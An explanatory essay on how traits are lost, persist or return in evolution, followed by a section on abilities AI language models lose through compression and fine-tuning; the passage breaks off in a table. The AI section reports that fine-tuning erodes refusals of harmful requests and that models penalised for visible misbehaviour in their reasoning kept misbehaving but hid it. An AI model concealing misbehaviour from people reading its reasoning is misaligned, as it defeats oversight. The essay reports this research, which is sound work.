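Venom resistance declined much further. Smith, Coss and colleagues (1993), in *Development of Antisnake Defenses in California Ground Squirrels (Spermophilus Beecheyi)*, found that it had fallen by about 59% in a population that had lived with few rattlesnakes for an estimated 9,000 years. If resistance kept declining at that proportional rate, it would halve about every 7,000 years, and only 0.3% would remain after 60,000 years. A population that had lived without rattlesnakes for about 60,000 years had very low resistance, though it belongs to a different subspecies.

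Arctic ground squirrels have lived without snakes for about 3 million years. Goldthwaite, Coss and Owings (1990), in *Evolutionary Dissipation of an Antisnake System*, found that laboratory-born Arctic squirrels behaved no differently towards a gopher snake than towards a rat. They still made many of the same movements as California squirrels. Coss and Biardi report that several threw material at a caged cat, which looks like the lynx that hunts them in the wild. Arctic squirrels still have a use for throwing but not for recognising snakes.

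It is less clear why the California squirrels still recognise snakes. Gopher snakes remain at some sites without rattlesnakes, so recognition may still save lives there. Coss and Biardi suggest that strong past selection left little genetic variation in the trait, or that the squirrels use the same perceptual abilities for other purposes. Their experiment did not test these explanations.

### How long mutation alone would take

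Some persistence needs no special explanation, because neutral decay is slow. By the neutral formula, the chance that an ability depending on n genes is still intact after t generations is about e^(−n × u × t). With a mutation rate u of one in a million, this gives:

| Genes needed | 100 generations | 70,000 generations | 3 million generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.99% | 93% | 5% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 50% | practically zero |
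| 100 | 99% | 0.1% | practically zero |

A trait that has lasted 100 generations without a use is therefore unremarkable. If ground squirrels breed once a year, the second column roughly describes those at Lake Tahoe and the third those in the Arctic. Nobody knows how many genes snake recognition depends on. If it is ten, slow neutral decay could explain both results, but if it is a hundred, something must have protected the trait in California.

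### Defences that wait for a trigger

The village weaverbird of Africa throws out eggs that the diederik cuckoo lays in its nest. The cuckoo's eggs mimic the weaver's, but a foreign egg is easier to spot because each female weaver's eggs look alike and differ from those of her neighbours. People took weavers to Hispaniola more than 200 years ago and to Mauritius in 1886. Neither island has a cuckoo that mimics weaver eggs. Since then, eggs within a clutch have become more varied, and eggs from different females have become more alike.

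For *Persistence of egg recognition in the absence of cuckoo brood parasitism* (2006), Lahti replaced an egg with a foreign one in 394 nests on Mauritius and Hispaniola and in The Gambia and South Africa. The island birds rejected fewer foreign eggs than the African birds did. They might have become worse at recognising them, or their own eggs might have made the task harder. To find out, Lahti took South African eggs to Mauritius, painted 71 eggs for use on Hispaniola, and measured how far each foreign egg differed from the most similar egg in the nest. When the difference was the same, island and African birds were equally likely to reject the egg. Recognition had therefore lasted about 60 generations on Mauritius and more than 100 on Hispaniola.

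Lahti (2008), in *Population Differentiation and Rapid Evolution of Egg Color*, found that the eggs of both island populations had evolved a more intense blue-green. In Africa, the population with the sunnier nesting climate also has the more intensely coloured eggs. Without cuckoos, the island populations' egg colour may be adapting to sunlight rather than simply decaying.

The red-billed leiothrix, an Asian songbird, shows a similar pattern after about a century in Hawaii. In *Egg color variation, but not egg rejection behavior, changes*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2014) put white model eggs into nests in Hawaii and China. All 17 Hawaiian pairs and all 19 Chinese pairs rejected them, excluding one deserted nest in each place. But the models did not mimic the birds' own eggs, so the test could have missed a modest decline in recognition.

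Yang and colleagues suggest that egg rejection persists because it reduces fitness very little, although birds sometimes throw out their own eggs by mistake. Behaviours that need a trigger do not always persist, however. *The persistence and evolutionary consequences of vestigial behaviours* describes water fleas that researchers revived from dormant eggs in lake mud. Six of ten clones from a period with many fish changed their response to light when they sensed chemicals from fish, compared with one of ten from about a decade later. The samples are small, and chance alone would produce a difference this large about 6% of the time.

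### Shared circuits, missing mutations and migrants

In Hawaii, male crickets whose altered wings make no sound still move them as if singing. The review of vestigial behaviours reports that some put as much effort into these movements as singing males do, even after about 50 generations of silence. The nerve circuits that drive the movements also serve other behaviours, so a mutation that stopped the movements might disrupt those behaviours too.

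This is a plausible case of buttressing pleiotropy, but 50 generations is a short time. Suppose that 1% of crickets carried a mutation that stopped the movements and raised fitness by 1%. After 50 generations, only 1.6% would carry it. If the advantage were 10%, about 54% would carry it. The persistence of the movements therefore rules out a large advantage to stopping them only if a suitable mutation was already fairly common.

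A population may lack such mutations if it was once very small. Père David's deer have lived in captivity for about 800 years, apparently with few or no ticks, but they still groom in ways that remove ticks. All living members of the species descend from 18 animals, which carried 36 copies of each gene. A variant that made up 1% of copies before the population crashed had a 0.99^36 ≈ 70% chance of being absent from all 36. The absence of such variants could have slowed the loss of grooming after the crash, but not during the earlier centuries in captivity.

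Migration can preserve a trait even when mutations that would remove it are available. As with sighted fish in caves, the trait's frequency settles at roughly m / s, where m is the migrants' share of each generation and s is the fraction by which the trait reduces fitness. With s at 1% and m at 0.1%, about a tenth of the population keeps the trait. If m exceeds s, nearly the whole population keeps it. Migration may explain why Baltic clams still respond to crabs by burrowing after several thousand years in places without crabs. Clam larvae drift in the sea, so some may come from places with crabs. But the response may also persist because it reduces fitness very little.

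Migration can also speed up the loss of a trait. In their review, Lahti and colleagues describe worms that lost their resistance to cadmium within 9 to 18 generations of a pollution clean-up, probably partly because non-resistant worms moved in. They found no definitive natural case in which low cost, a lack of mutations or migration had preserved a useless trait.

### Uses that are hard to see

Dodder (*Cuscuta*) is a leafless vine that takes water and sugar from other plants. Lahti and colleagues report that its photosynthesis genes still appear to be under strong purifying selection, meaning that plants in which these genes break leave fewer descendants. If dodder no longer needed the genes, they should have decayed. One proposal is that it uses them to make oils for its seeds.

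A low dN/dS ratio reveals that a gene has been useful, but not what for. It also responds slowly to change. Suppose that a gene had a ratio of 0.1 while it was useful, and became useless for the last tenth of the period the comparison covers. Its average ratio would be

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19

which still looks like purifying selection.

Unused wings and shrunken toes tend to vary more in size between individuals, and often differ between the left and right sides of the same animal. In one field study of wild radish that Lahti and colleagues cite, sexual function became more variable over nine generations, but its average did not fall significantly.

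A vestige may still have a lesser use. *A critical survey of vestigial structures in the postcranial skeletons* (Senter and Moch, 2015) gives two examples. The thin splint bones beside a horse's main foot bones no longer support toes, but they guide ligaments and anchor muscles. A whale's pelvis, which no longer supports legs, anchors muscles of the reproductive system.

Anatomy suggests that the pelvic bones of whales and dolphins play a role in mating, and a comparison between species supports this. In 2014 James Dines, Matthew Dean and colleagues found that species with relatively large testes, a sign that males compete to fertilise females, also tend to have large pelvic bones for their body length. The front ribs did not follow this pattern.

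Lahti and colleagues mention two rival explanations for why the human appendix persists. It may help the immune system, or a smaller appendix may have a poorer blood supply and become inflamed more often. In the second case, selection could stop the appendix from shrinking further even if it does nothing useful.

A *knockout* experiment disables a gene or removes a part to see what happens without it. Surgeons have in effect done this to millions of people by removing the appendix. Most live normally afterwards, but that doesn't show the organ is useless. If 5% of people die before adulthood and the appendix changes this figure by 0.1 percentage points, a study would need about 760,000 people with an appendix and as many without to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Selection could still act on a difference this small in a population with an Ne of 10,000, where Ne × s would be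 about 10.

Direct measurements of cost have the same limitation. Competition between bacteria can reveal a 1% difference in fitness, as in the ribose experiments, but researchers can rarely measure so small a difference in wild animals.

### Costly signals

A peacock's tail takes energy to grow and makes escape harder, but it isn't useless if it brings him enough mates. The idea that its cost makes it a reliable signal comes from the biologist Amotz Zahavi, who proposed it in 1975. Alan Grafen later showed mathematically how this could work. The invented numbers below illustrate the idea:

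| Male | Chance of surviving to breed | Mates if he survives | Expected mates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, short tail | 90% | 1 | 0.9 |
| Healthy, long tail | 80% | 2 | 1.6 |
| Weak, short tail | 70% | 1 | 0.7 |
| Weak, long tail | 30% | 2 | 0.6 |

A long tail raises a healthy male's fitness and lowers a weak male's. If long tails were no handicap, weak males would grow them too, and females would learn nothing from them. The signal therefore depends on long tails handicapping weak males more than healthy ones.

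Evidence that peahens prefer males with more elaborate tails is mixed. Marion Petrie and Tim Halliday found in 1994 that males mated less after the researchers cut eyespots from their tails. Mariko Takahashi and colleagues watched another population for seven years and, in 2008, reported no sign of this preference.

A costly signal lasts only while the response it brings helps the animal more than the signal harms it. If females stopped responding, a long tail would be only a burden, and selection would act against it. The review of vestigial behaviours notes that animals often lose conspicuous sexual signals.

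### Does behaviour outlast anatomy?

The same review lists several animals whose behaviour has outlasted a related part of the body:

| Animal | Reduced or lost | Still present | Time since selection changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Village weaverbird | Distinctive egg colours | Egg recognition | 60 to over 100 generations |
| California ground squirrel | Venom resistance | Snake recognition | 70,000 years or more |
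| Hawaiian cricket | Sound-producing wing structures | Singing movements | At least 50 generations |
| Lake stickleback | Armour | Responses to predators | Up to 20,000 years |
| Santa Catalina rattlesnake | Working rattle | Tail shaking | Unknown |

A behaviour that appears only when triggered is partly protected from selection, and losing the related body part can protect it too. Once a cricket's wings are silent, its singing movements no longer attract parasitic flies, so selection can act only on the energy those movements use.

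*Paradoxical Exception to Island Tameness* argues that relaxed selection does not explain the missing rattle well, because snakes without one still shake their tails. But the rattle and the tail-shaking could decay at different speeds if one reduces fitness more or depends on more genes.

Nobody has yet tested the general pattern quantitatively. Researchers found many of the examples by chance, and a snake without a rattle is more likely to be noticed if it still shakes its tail than if it lies still. Researchers may also overlook traits that persist. Richard Coss's *Effects of Relaxed Natural Selection on the Evolution of Behavior* (1999) points out that researchers who compare populations usually look for differences and often ignore similarities. Behaviour also varies from one occasion to the next, so a small decline is hard to detect.

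Some useless traits do decline. Northern quolls, small Australian marsupials, lost their defences against predators within 13 generations of moving to a predator-free island. Guppies that researchers moved to a stream with few predators still schooled as before after about 50 generations, but another guppy population's defences had declined after about 100.

### Inferring usefulness from persistence

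A trait's persistence is the strongest evidence that it is useful when the trait has lasted much longer than neutral decay would allow and migrants are not replenishing it. Even then, selection may be preserving the genes for a different effect. For example, strong purifying selection on a gene that builds both a cricket's singing circuit and its walking circuit would not show that silent singing is useful.

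The opposite mistake is to call a trait useless because its use is not obvious. Some biologists proposed that baleen whales' long migrations were left over from a time when oceans were smaller and the whales' feeding and wintering grounds were closer together. More recent evidence suggests that the journeys help whales save energy.

Useful traits don't always persist either. Drift can remove them from a small population, as it probably removed DNA repair genes from *Buchnera*. An animal may also fail to develop a useful behaviour without the experience that normally produces it, as moose do when they grow up without wolves. Selection can also remove a defence during a safe period, even if the population will need it later. One population of sticklebacks with reduced armour died out after people introduced pike to its lake.

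## Family trees and whether lost traits return

The sticklebacks of Lake Washington regained their full armour within decades because some of them still had the version of *Eda* that produces it. A species whose members have all lacked a trait for millions of years has no such variation to draw on, and many biologists have thought that a complex trait lost for so long cannot return.

### Dollo's law

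In 1893 the Belgian palaeontologist Louis Dollo proposed that an organism can never return, even partly, to a state its ancestors passed through. In *Loss, persistence and reversal of phenotypic traits*, Forni, Fusco and colleagues (2026) point out that this wording allows a lost trait to reappear, provided it isn't an exact copy of the old one.

Biologists now usually apply "Dollo's law" to single traits, and often count any reappearance as a violation. *Challenging and redefining Dollo's law of evolution* (Jackman, Lynch and Gibert, 2025) gives the modern reasoning, which is that a lost structure cannot reappear because mutations accumulate in the genes needed to form it. The law concerns complex traits, since a trait that depends on one or two genes can switch back and forth fairly easily. The biologist Richard Dawkins, quoted in Carleton University's *Backpedalling on backwards evolution*,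 treats the law as a matter of probability, because evolution is unlikely to follow the same long series of steps twice, in either direction.

### How long an unused gene lasts

In 1994 Charles Marshall, Elizabeth Raff and Rudolf Raff quantified the genetic argument by using measured rates of DNA change to estimate how long a gene could stay silenced and still work when switched back on. They found a realistic chance of revival after 0.5 to 6 million years, but practically none after more than 10 million unless another use had preserved the gene.

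The limit depends on how much DNA has to stay intact. Suppose that each DNA letter changes about twice in a billion years, and that one change in three is disabling. By the neutral decay formula, a gene of 1,000 letters then has a half-life of

0.69 / (1,000 × 0.000000002 × 1/3) ≈ 1 million years

The same calculation gives about 100 million years for a ten-letter binding site, where a protein attaches to switch a gene on or off. Forni, Fusco and colleagues cite simulations with a similar pattern, in which long genes become hard to revive after about a million years, while stretches shorter than 100 letters can still be restored after tens of millions.

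An organ needs many genes, so the full set stays intact for less time than a single unused gene would. But many of those genes also help to build or run something else, and purifying selection preserves them as long as that use lasts. Humans, for example, cannot make vitamin C because the gene for the last enzyme in the pathway is broken. The genes for the earlier steps still work because the body needs them for other purposes.

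Teeth show the same split between shared and specialised genes. Birds have kept much of the early signalling that starts a tooth, and researchers have induced chickens to begin growing teeth. These teeth have no enamel or dentine, and the bird genes for making both appear to have decayed. *Molecular Tooth Decay* found no placental mammal lineage that had regained enamel after the enamel gene *ENAM* decayed.

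### How a family tree can suggest a return

Nobody has watched a species regain a complex trait after millions of years, so most of the evidence comes from family trees. For example, a tree might show five insect species with a distant winged ancestor. Species A split off first, then B, then C, and finally D and E separated from each other. Only E has wings. The group may have lost its wings once, before A split off, and E may have regained them. Or A, B, C and D may each have lost their wings separately.

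The first history needs two changes and the second needs four, so a simple count favours regain. But a regain may be much less likely than a loss. Suppose that wings have a 10% chance of disappearing along any one branch of the tree, and a chance r of returning along a branch that lacks them. The probabilities of the two histories are

One loss and a regain: 0.1 × r × (1 − r)^7

Four losses: 0.1^4 × 0.9^5

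The powers of seven and five cover the branches on which nothing changes. The result depends on r:

| Chance of regain compared with loss | More likely history |
|---|---|
| Equal | One loss and a regain, by 81 to 1 |
| 10 times lower | One loss and a regain, by 16 to 1 |
| 100 times lower | One loss and a regain, by 1.7 to 1 |
| 1,000 times lower | Four losses, by 6 to 1 |

Every row uses the same species and the same tree. If the chance of loss per branch were 30%, four losses would already be the better explanation when regain was 100 times less likely than loss.

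Researchers usually estimate these rates from the tree, and the estimates can be badly wrong. Goldberg and Igić (2008), in *On Phylogenetic Tests of Irreversible Evolution*, identified two main reasons. A method that wrongly assumes a wingless ancestor will count wings that a lineage always had as regained. Methods also go wrong if they ignore a trait's effect on how often species split or die out. For example, wingless species could be common because they split often, even if insects rarely lose their wings. Goldberg and Igić argued that stronger tests need evidence beyond the tree and the traits of living species, but they did not conclude that the published cases of regain were false.

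### Wings in stick insects

In *Loss and recovery of wings in stick insects*, Whiting, Bradler and Maxwell (2003) compared DNA from 35 species and concluded that stick insects diversified without wings and that some later regained flight. AlertNet reported that wings returned at least four times, and Y Magazine reported in *Why Walk When You Can Fly?* that they returned about 50 million years after the loss.

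Larger studies have supported the claim. Forni, Martelossi and colleagues (2022), in *Macroevolutionary Analyses Provide New Evidence of Phasmid Wings Evolution*, inferred 23 regains and 15 losses across 322 species. When they ruled out regain, the tree required 61 losses and the model fitted much worse. They still inferred regains when they assumed a winged ancestor, which answers one of Goldberg and Igić's concerns. Bank and Bradler (2022), in *A second view on the evolution of flight*, inferred about 22 regains and 42 losses among 513 stick insects, or 76 losses if regain was ruled out. They also found no sign that wings affected how fast new species formed.

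Bank and Bradler add evidence from ocelli, small extra eyes that help insects keep their balance in flight. Fewer than half of the fully winged stick insects they examined have ocelli, and those that do belong to five separate groups. This pattern would make sense if wings returned first and ocelli followed in only some lineages. It would be odd if stick insects had flown all along, because many good fliers would have lost a useful organ. The argument requires ocelli, a second complex organ, to have returned as well, so it may not persuade someone who doubts that wings did.

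Forni, Martelossi and colleagues consistently inferred that stick insects had regained wings, until they assumed that regain was more than 30 times less likely than loss. Insects as a whole have lost wings thousands of times, with very few proposed regains, which suggests that the ratio of losses to regains is well above 30. However, biologists who assumed that wings never return would have counted every transition as a loss, so that comparison is partly circular. Stick insects may also differ from other insects.

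Fossils weaken part of the case that stick insects regained lost wings. The wingless genus *Timema* branched off before all other living stick insects, which makes a wingless common ancestor seem more likely. But *Independent wing reductions and losses among stick and leaf insects* (Yang, Engel and colleagues, 2023) describes young insects from *Timema*'s lineage, preserved in amber about 99 million years ago, that had wing buds. When the team included fossils in the family tree, the analysis pointed to a winged common ancestor, with the two main branches reducing or losing their wings separately.

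This result doesn't rule out later regains. The other studies place them within the larger branch, where Yang and colleagues' tree could not resolve relationships. Bank and Bradler had estimated a 49% probability that the ancestor of all living stick insects was wingless, but an 84% probability for the ancestor of the larger branch. Wings could have disappeared early in that branch and returned later. Insects use some of the same genes to build wings and legs, so wingless species could have kept much of what is needed to build wings. Regain is therefore plausible, but fossils from within the larger branch would test it better than another tree of living species.

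### Lower teeth in a frog

Frogs generally have no teeth in the lower jaw, though many have them in the upper. The marsupial frog *Gastrotheca guentheri* has teeth in both jaws. In 2011 John Wiens used a family tree of 170 species to estimate that the ancestors of modern frogs lost their lower teeth more than 230 million years ago, and that *G. guentheri* regained them within the last 17 million years.

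If lower teeth could not return, the ancestors of this frog must have kept them for over 200 million years while all the other surviving lineages lost them separately. As with the five insects, each extra loss makes this history less likely, but here there are many more losses. Regain would have to be extraordinarily rare for repeated loss to be the better explanation, so the frog is a stronger case for regain than the stick insects.

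It is less clear that the frog revived something unused for 200 million years. *The metamorphic transition of the frog mouth* (2025) looked for traces of tooth formation in the lower jaw of another frog, *Osteopilus septentrionalis*, while its upper teeth were developing. There were no tooth buds, and only one of the early tooth genes examined, *Sox2*, was active there. But the upper jaw still made teeth, so selection had preserved the genes for making them. The ancestors of *G. guentheri* may only have needed a change, not yet identified, that switched tooth development on in the lower jaw.

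An experiment on zebrafish shows that a small change can bring back a lost trait. Zebrafish have teeth in the throat but none in the mouth. In *Blocking endogenous retinoic acid degradation induces oral tooth formation in zebrafish* (2024), researchers stopped embryos from breaking down retinoic acid, a signalling molecule, and teeth formed in the mouth. The treatment also moved the mouth further back and altered the activity of other genes, so a wild fish might not survive a mutation with the same effects.

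### Egg-laying in lizards and snakes

One species of sand boa lays eggs, although its ancestors apparently bore live young. Forni, Fusco and colleagues estimate that egg-laying returned about 60 million years after it was lost. The evidence is mainly the boa's position in the family tree, among relatives that bear live young. Alternatively, its ancestors may always have laid eggs, and live birth may have evolved separately in several related lineages. This explanation requires more evolutionary changes, but live birth has evolved often in reptiles, so the number of changes alone doesn't settle the question.

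The main biological objection to a return to egg-laying is how much it requires. *Understanding the evolution of viviparity using intraspecific variation in reproductive mode* (2022) lists shell-making glands, muscles that turn the egg while the shell forms, nesting behaviour and a change in when the mother supplies calcium. Many of these traits have probably decayed in species whose ancestors switched to live birth long ago. According to the review, a return is more plausible in species that still include both egg-laying and live-bearing populations.

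Results from a South American lizard family fit this view. In *phytools 2.0* (2024), the best-supported model allowed some live-bearing lineages to return to egg-laying, but it also included a live-bearing state from which no lineage could return. Including this state improves the model's fit, but nobody observed it directly. It might correspond to lineages that have lost too much of the machinery for laying eggs.

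### A receptor that could not go back

Bridgham, Ortlund and Thornton (2009) showed in *An epistatic ratchet constrains the direction of glucocorticoid receptor evolution* that even a gene in constant use can lose the ability to evolve back to an earlier function.

They studied a receptor, a protein that responds to hormones by switching genes on. More than 400 million years ago, an ancestral version responded to aldosterone, to a related hormone called DOC and, more weakly, to cortisol. About 40 million years later, its descendant responded only to cortisol. The team inferred the sequences of both proteins from those of living animals and made the proteins in the laboratory. The two differed by 37 amino acids, but putting just seven from the later protein into the older one made it specific to cortisol.

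When the researchers reversed those seven changes in the later protein, it stopped responding to any hormone instead of regaining its old function. They compared the two structures and found five other changes that had made the old shape unstable. When they reversed these five as well, the protein again responded to all three hormones, though slightly less sensitively than the ancestor.

Joseph Thornton, who led the work, compares this to moving a bed and then putting a dresser where the bed had been. The bed can't go back until someone moves the dresser. According to the University of Oregon's *Ratchet-like genetic mutations make evolution irreversible*, the five blocking changes had little or no direct effect on the protein's function when they occurred.

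Selection for the old function could not easily undo them, because reversing the five alone does nothing to restore it and often makes the protein worse. Even if every reversal were harmless, each would have to spread by drift. If a particular DNA letter mutates back once in a billion generations, a single reversal takes about a billion generations on average to occur and reach fixation. Five such reversals, drifting independently, take about

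(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5) × 1 billion ≈ 2.3 billion generations

Bridgham and colleagues studied a single protein and tested only the direct route back, so other mutations might still compensate for the five. They expect similar ratchets wherever a change in function depends on several interacting mutations. They expect traits that changed through one mutation, or through several that act independently, to be easy to reverse.

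The experiment suggests that shared genes offer only limited reassurance that a lost trait can return. A gene's other use may keep it working for hundreds of millions of years, but during that time the gene can change in ways that suit that use and prevent the old one.

### What a return requires

The time since a trait was lost matters mainly because the genes and developmental steps needed to produce it can disappear. Within the first few million years, even genes with no other use may still work. After 50 million years or more, a return is plausible only if the organism has kept most of the developmental programme for another purpose or can get the missing parts elsewhere.

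The genes for building a lost body part most clearly survive when similar parts still use them. The Eurasian lynx has regained a lower molar that other cats lack, and its other teeth had kept the necessary genes in use. An ability may also survive unnoticed because the organism uses it only in some conditions. Biologists thought that parasitic wasps had lost the ability to make fat more than 200 million years ago, until they found that the wasp *Leptopilina heterotoma* makes it when its host contains little fat. Some abilities that seem to have returned may therefore never have been lost.

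Lost genes can also come back from another lineage. Some yeasts lost the genes for digesting the sugar galactose and regained them from other yeasts tens of millions of years later. The fish *Tomeurus gracilis* seems to have returned from live birth to egg-laying, but Forni, Fusco and colleagues cite evidence that its ancestors acquired the ability by interbreeding with egg-layers. A trait can return this way only if a relative has kept it and the two lineages can still exchange DNA.

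The loss of a trait is nearly permanent when its specialised genes have decayed or disappeared, no other lineage can supply them, and later changes have made the old design unworkable. *Buchnera*, which is confined to aphid cells and cannot take up foreign DNA, comes close to meeting these conditions.

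## Experiments on what AI systems lose

Biologists can only infer what *Buchnera* lost, but AI researchers can save an exact copy of a system before they change it and give both versions the same test. Lenski's group similarly thaws ancestral bacteria to compare them with their descendants.

Most of these experiments use *language models*, programs that learn to predict text and can then answer questions or carry out tasks. A model's abilities depend on its *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts. A model may lose an ability because keeping it takes resources, such as memory or extra words in its answers. It may also lose one through interference, when training for one thing changes weights that another ability needs, or through neglect, when the people deciding what to keep never test for it. The researchers measured things like correct answers, refusals of harmful requests and the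 use of tools, but none measured consciousness or wellbeing.

### Compression

Large models need a lot of memory and computing power, so developers compress them to save money. *Pruning* removes weights, usually by setting them to zero. *Quantisation* stores each weight less precisely, for example with 4 bits instead of 16. *Distillation* trains a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". The amount saved depends on the size of the whole model and doesn't determine which abilities get worse.

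An early study of image classifiers, *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (Hooker, Courville and colleagues, 2019), found that average accuracy can hide uneven losses. Pruning away 90% of the networks' weights lowered accuracy on a standard collection of photographs only from 76.7% to 72.6%. But in 637 of the 1,000 categories, accuracy changed by significantly more or less than the average. Pruned and unpruned networks typically gave different answers for about a tenth of the images, many of them unusual or ambiguous. The unpruned networks correctly classified only 40% of a sample of these images, and people judged that a fifth of the sample had a wrong or inadequate label. Pruning therefore did most harm where the original networks were already unreliable.

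For language models, von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026), in *UniComp*, compared all three methods. The table gives the percentage of its original score that one model, Llama 3.1 8B, kept in each area:

| Method | Knowledge | Reasoning | Following instructions | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning half the weights (Wanda) | 84 | 40 | 73 | 101 |
| Pruning half the weights (SparseGPT) | 86 | 48 | 88 | 101 |
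| 4-bit quantisation (GPTQ) | 100 | 81 | 89 | 84 |
| 4-bit quantisation (AWQ) | 100 | 87 | 100 | 98 |
| Distillation into half the layers (Minitron) | 92 | 47 | 49 | 86 |

The models retained knowledge best and usually retained reasoning worst. Safety, which includes refusing to help with misuse, did not follow either pattern. Across 17 combinations of model and method, how much performance a model kept was practically uncorrelated with how much safety it kept.

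Some of the reasoning ability was lost because the pruning wasn't set up to preserve it. Pruning methods run sample text, usually ordinary web text, through a model to identify which weights matter. When von Rad and colleagues used maths and science questions instead, a pruned Llama model's score on school maths problems rose from 37% to 55%, compared with 77% for the original model. Changing the sample therefore avoided nearly half the loss without keeping any more weights. The sample drew partly on the same collection of problems as the test, which may exaggerate the gain. Von Rad and colleagues suspect that the choice of compression methods is similarly biased, because developers mostly judge compression by knowledge tests.

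A pruned model may still hold information that it fails to give in an answer. Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, removed half the weights of the model Qwen3-8B. Its accuracy on open questions fell by 1.1 percentage points in English and 21.3 in Swahili. When it got an open question wrong, it could often still pick the right answer from a list. In those cases, the first piece of the right answer typically ranked third or fourth among the model's possible next words.

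With one try per question, pruning lowered accuracy across the languages from 46.9% to 37.8%. With ten tries, the share of questions with at least one right answer hardly changed, going from 57.0% to 56.3%. Adding a single worked example to the prompt reduced the gap between the original and pruned models in Swahili from 23.5 points to 5.5. But pruning probably destroys some information, since extra tries recovered few of the missed answers in Bengali and Telugu, and smaller models more often failed to recognise the right answer at all.

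Small models can also lose the meaning of a word and go on using it. Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026), in *Saying, Not Knowing*, asked models to define 429 rare English words and use them in sentences. After quantisation to about 2.6 bits per weight, models with fewer than 2 billion weights gave 20% to 67% fewer correct definitions, but most still included the words in sentences. One model that had defined "dirge" correctly before quantisation wrote afterwards about taking "a dirge through Europe". In one family, the model with 1.5 billion weights lost 67% of its correct definitions, while the one with 7 billion lost 4%.

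In these small models, performance fell more on rare words than on common ones, but rare knowledge isn't always lost first. In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) applied 11 compression methods to three models with 8 to 9 billion weights. Mild compression affected accuracy on famous and obscure subjects about equally. Under stronger compression, the models lost a larger share of their accuracy on famous subjects, though they were still most accurate on those. Singh and colleagues point out that the two studies used models of different sizes and measured rarity differently, so the results need not conflict.

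Compression can also weaken behaviours that developers trained into a model. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) used questions that test for social stereotypes. After quantisation to 3 bits, models gave some stereotyped answers to 6% to 21% of the questions on which they had previously shown no bias. They also answered "unknown" less often.

### Forgetting after further training

Developers often train a finished model further on a narrower set of examples, which is called *fine-tuning*. The model can lose an old skill during this training even if keeping it wouldn't hurt performance on the new examples, because old and new skills share the same weights and learning a new one can disrupt an old one. Researchers call severe cases *catastrophic forgetting*.

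Ordinary commercial training seems to cause less forgetting than the term "catastrophic forgetting" suggests. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) compared almost 30 models with their earlier versions. It counted the questions that a model answered correctly before the training but wrongly afterwards, and corrected for lucky guesses. Forgetting was mostly low to moderate, with larger losses in culture and general knowledge. Larger models generally forgot less, and many models improved at maths.

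Even a large drop in accuracy can be mostly reversible. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), accuracy on an old task fell to about 10% within 150 steps of training on a new one. The researchers then briefly retrained the model on half of the old examples and tested it on the other half, and accuracy returned to nearly 100%. Since the retraining did not include the test examples, the model must have retained what it had learned about them. The same procedure still restored accuracy to 96% after training on the new task had finished.

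Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, explain how knowledge can disappear and return. They taught a model two sets of invented biographies, then trained it on new people whose details resembled only the second set. The model's recall of the first set collapsed, partly recovered while training continued on the new people alone, and then slowly declined.

Early in training, the model's internal representations of all the facts moved in the same direction, towards the new answers. This shared shift made recall of the first set collapse, but it left the differences between those facts almost intact. Once the model had learned the new facts one by one, the shift interfered with recalling them too, and further training reversed it. Meanwhile, small changes specific to each old fact accumulated and caused the lasting loss. When Palit and colleagues removed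 the shared shift, the collapse disappeared.

How much a model forgets also depends on how it is trained. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate supplied answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning for the same improvement on a new task. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same in two families of models and attribute it to the model's learning from its own outputs. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), reinforcement learning preserved more of a model's internal circuits but taught the new task more slowly.

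Developers can also mix old training examples in with the new ones, which is called *replay*. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes replay as a simple and effective remedy for forgetting.

### Refusals that stop working

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but this training is unusually fragile. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 100 harmless examples. The share of unsafe answers to a set of harmful requests rose from almost zero to as much as 85.7%, while accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found that fine-tuning on school maths problems also weakened refusals substantially, though less than fine-tuning on harmful material did.

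This looks like interference, because the examples included no harmful requests, so a tendency to refuse them neither helped nor hurt during the training. Guo and colleagues found that the examples that conflicted least with the safety training did about as much damage as those that conflicted most. Earlier researchers had attributed the damage to a few conflicting examples.

The fine-tuned models evidently still detected harmful requests. A signal to refuse still built up from layer to layer, but a stronger signal to comply overrode it near the output. Retraining on a few safety examples restored the refusals. Even without retraining, adding a fixed refusal-style opening could halve the number of unsafe answers.

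### Readable reasoning and a market for agents

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read it to check what a model is doing. If training rewards only correct answers, the written reasoning helps a model earn the reward only when it improves the answer, whether or not a person can follow it. If training also rewards brevity, each additional word reduces the reward.

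Readable text can also become a less reliable guide to what a model is doing. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025) that penalised models during training whenever their written reasoning revealed misbehaviour. Under strong enough pressure, the models kept misbehaving but hid it.

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of reward on populations of 20 *agents*, here copies of the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 that each worked on a task. Each population lasted 25 rounds, and in every round the agents had to multiply and subtract five-digit numbers. The agents differed only in their system prompt, a short set of instructions for how the model should behave.

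Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. In the accuracy market, it lost 500 for a wrong answer. In the token market, it lost nothing for a wrong answer but paid one unit for every *token* (a word or piece of a word) it wrote. Bankrupt agents dropped out. To replace each one, the researchers picked one of the five most profitable agents and had the model rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation". The new agent inherited only the prompt. Unlike the programs in Tierra, the agents did not copy themselves.

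A third population had no prices. Two random agents dropped out each round, and the replacements got rewritten prompts from random survivors. This showed what rewriting did without selection. The researchers ran each version ten times:

| Population | Correct answers, first round | Correct answers, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
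| Accuracy market | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
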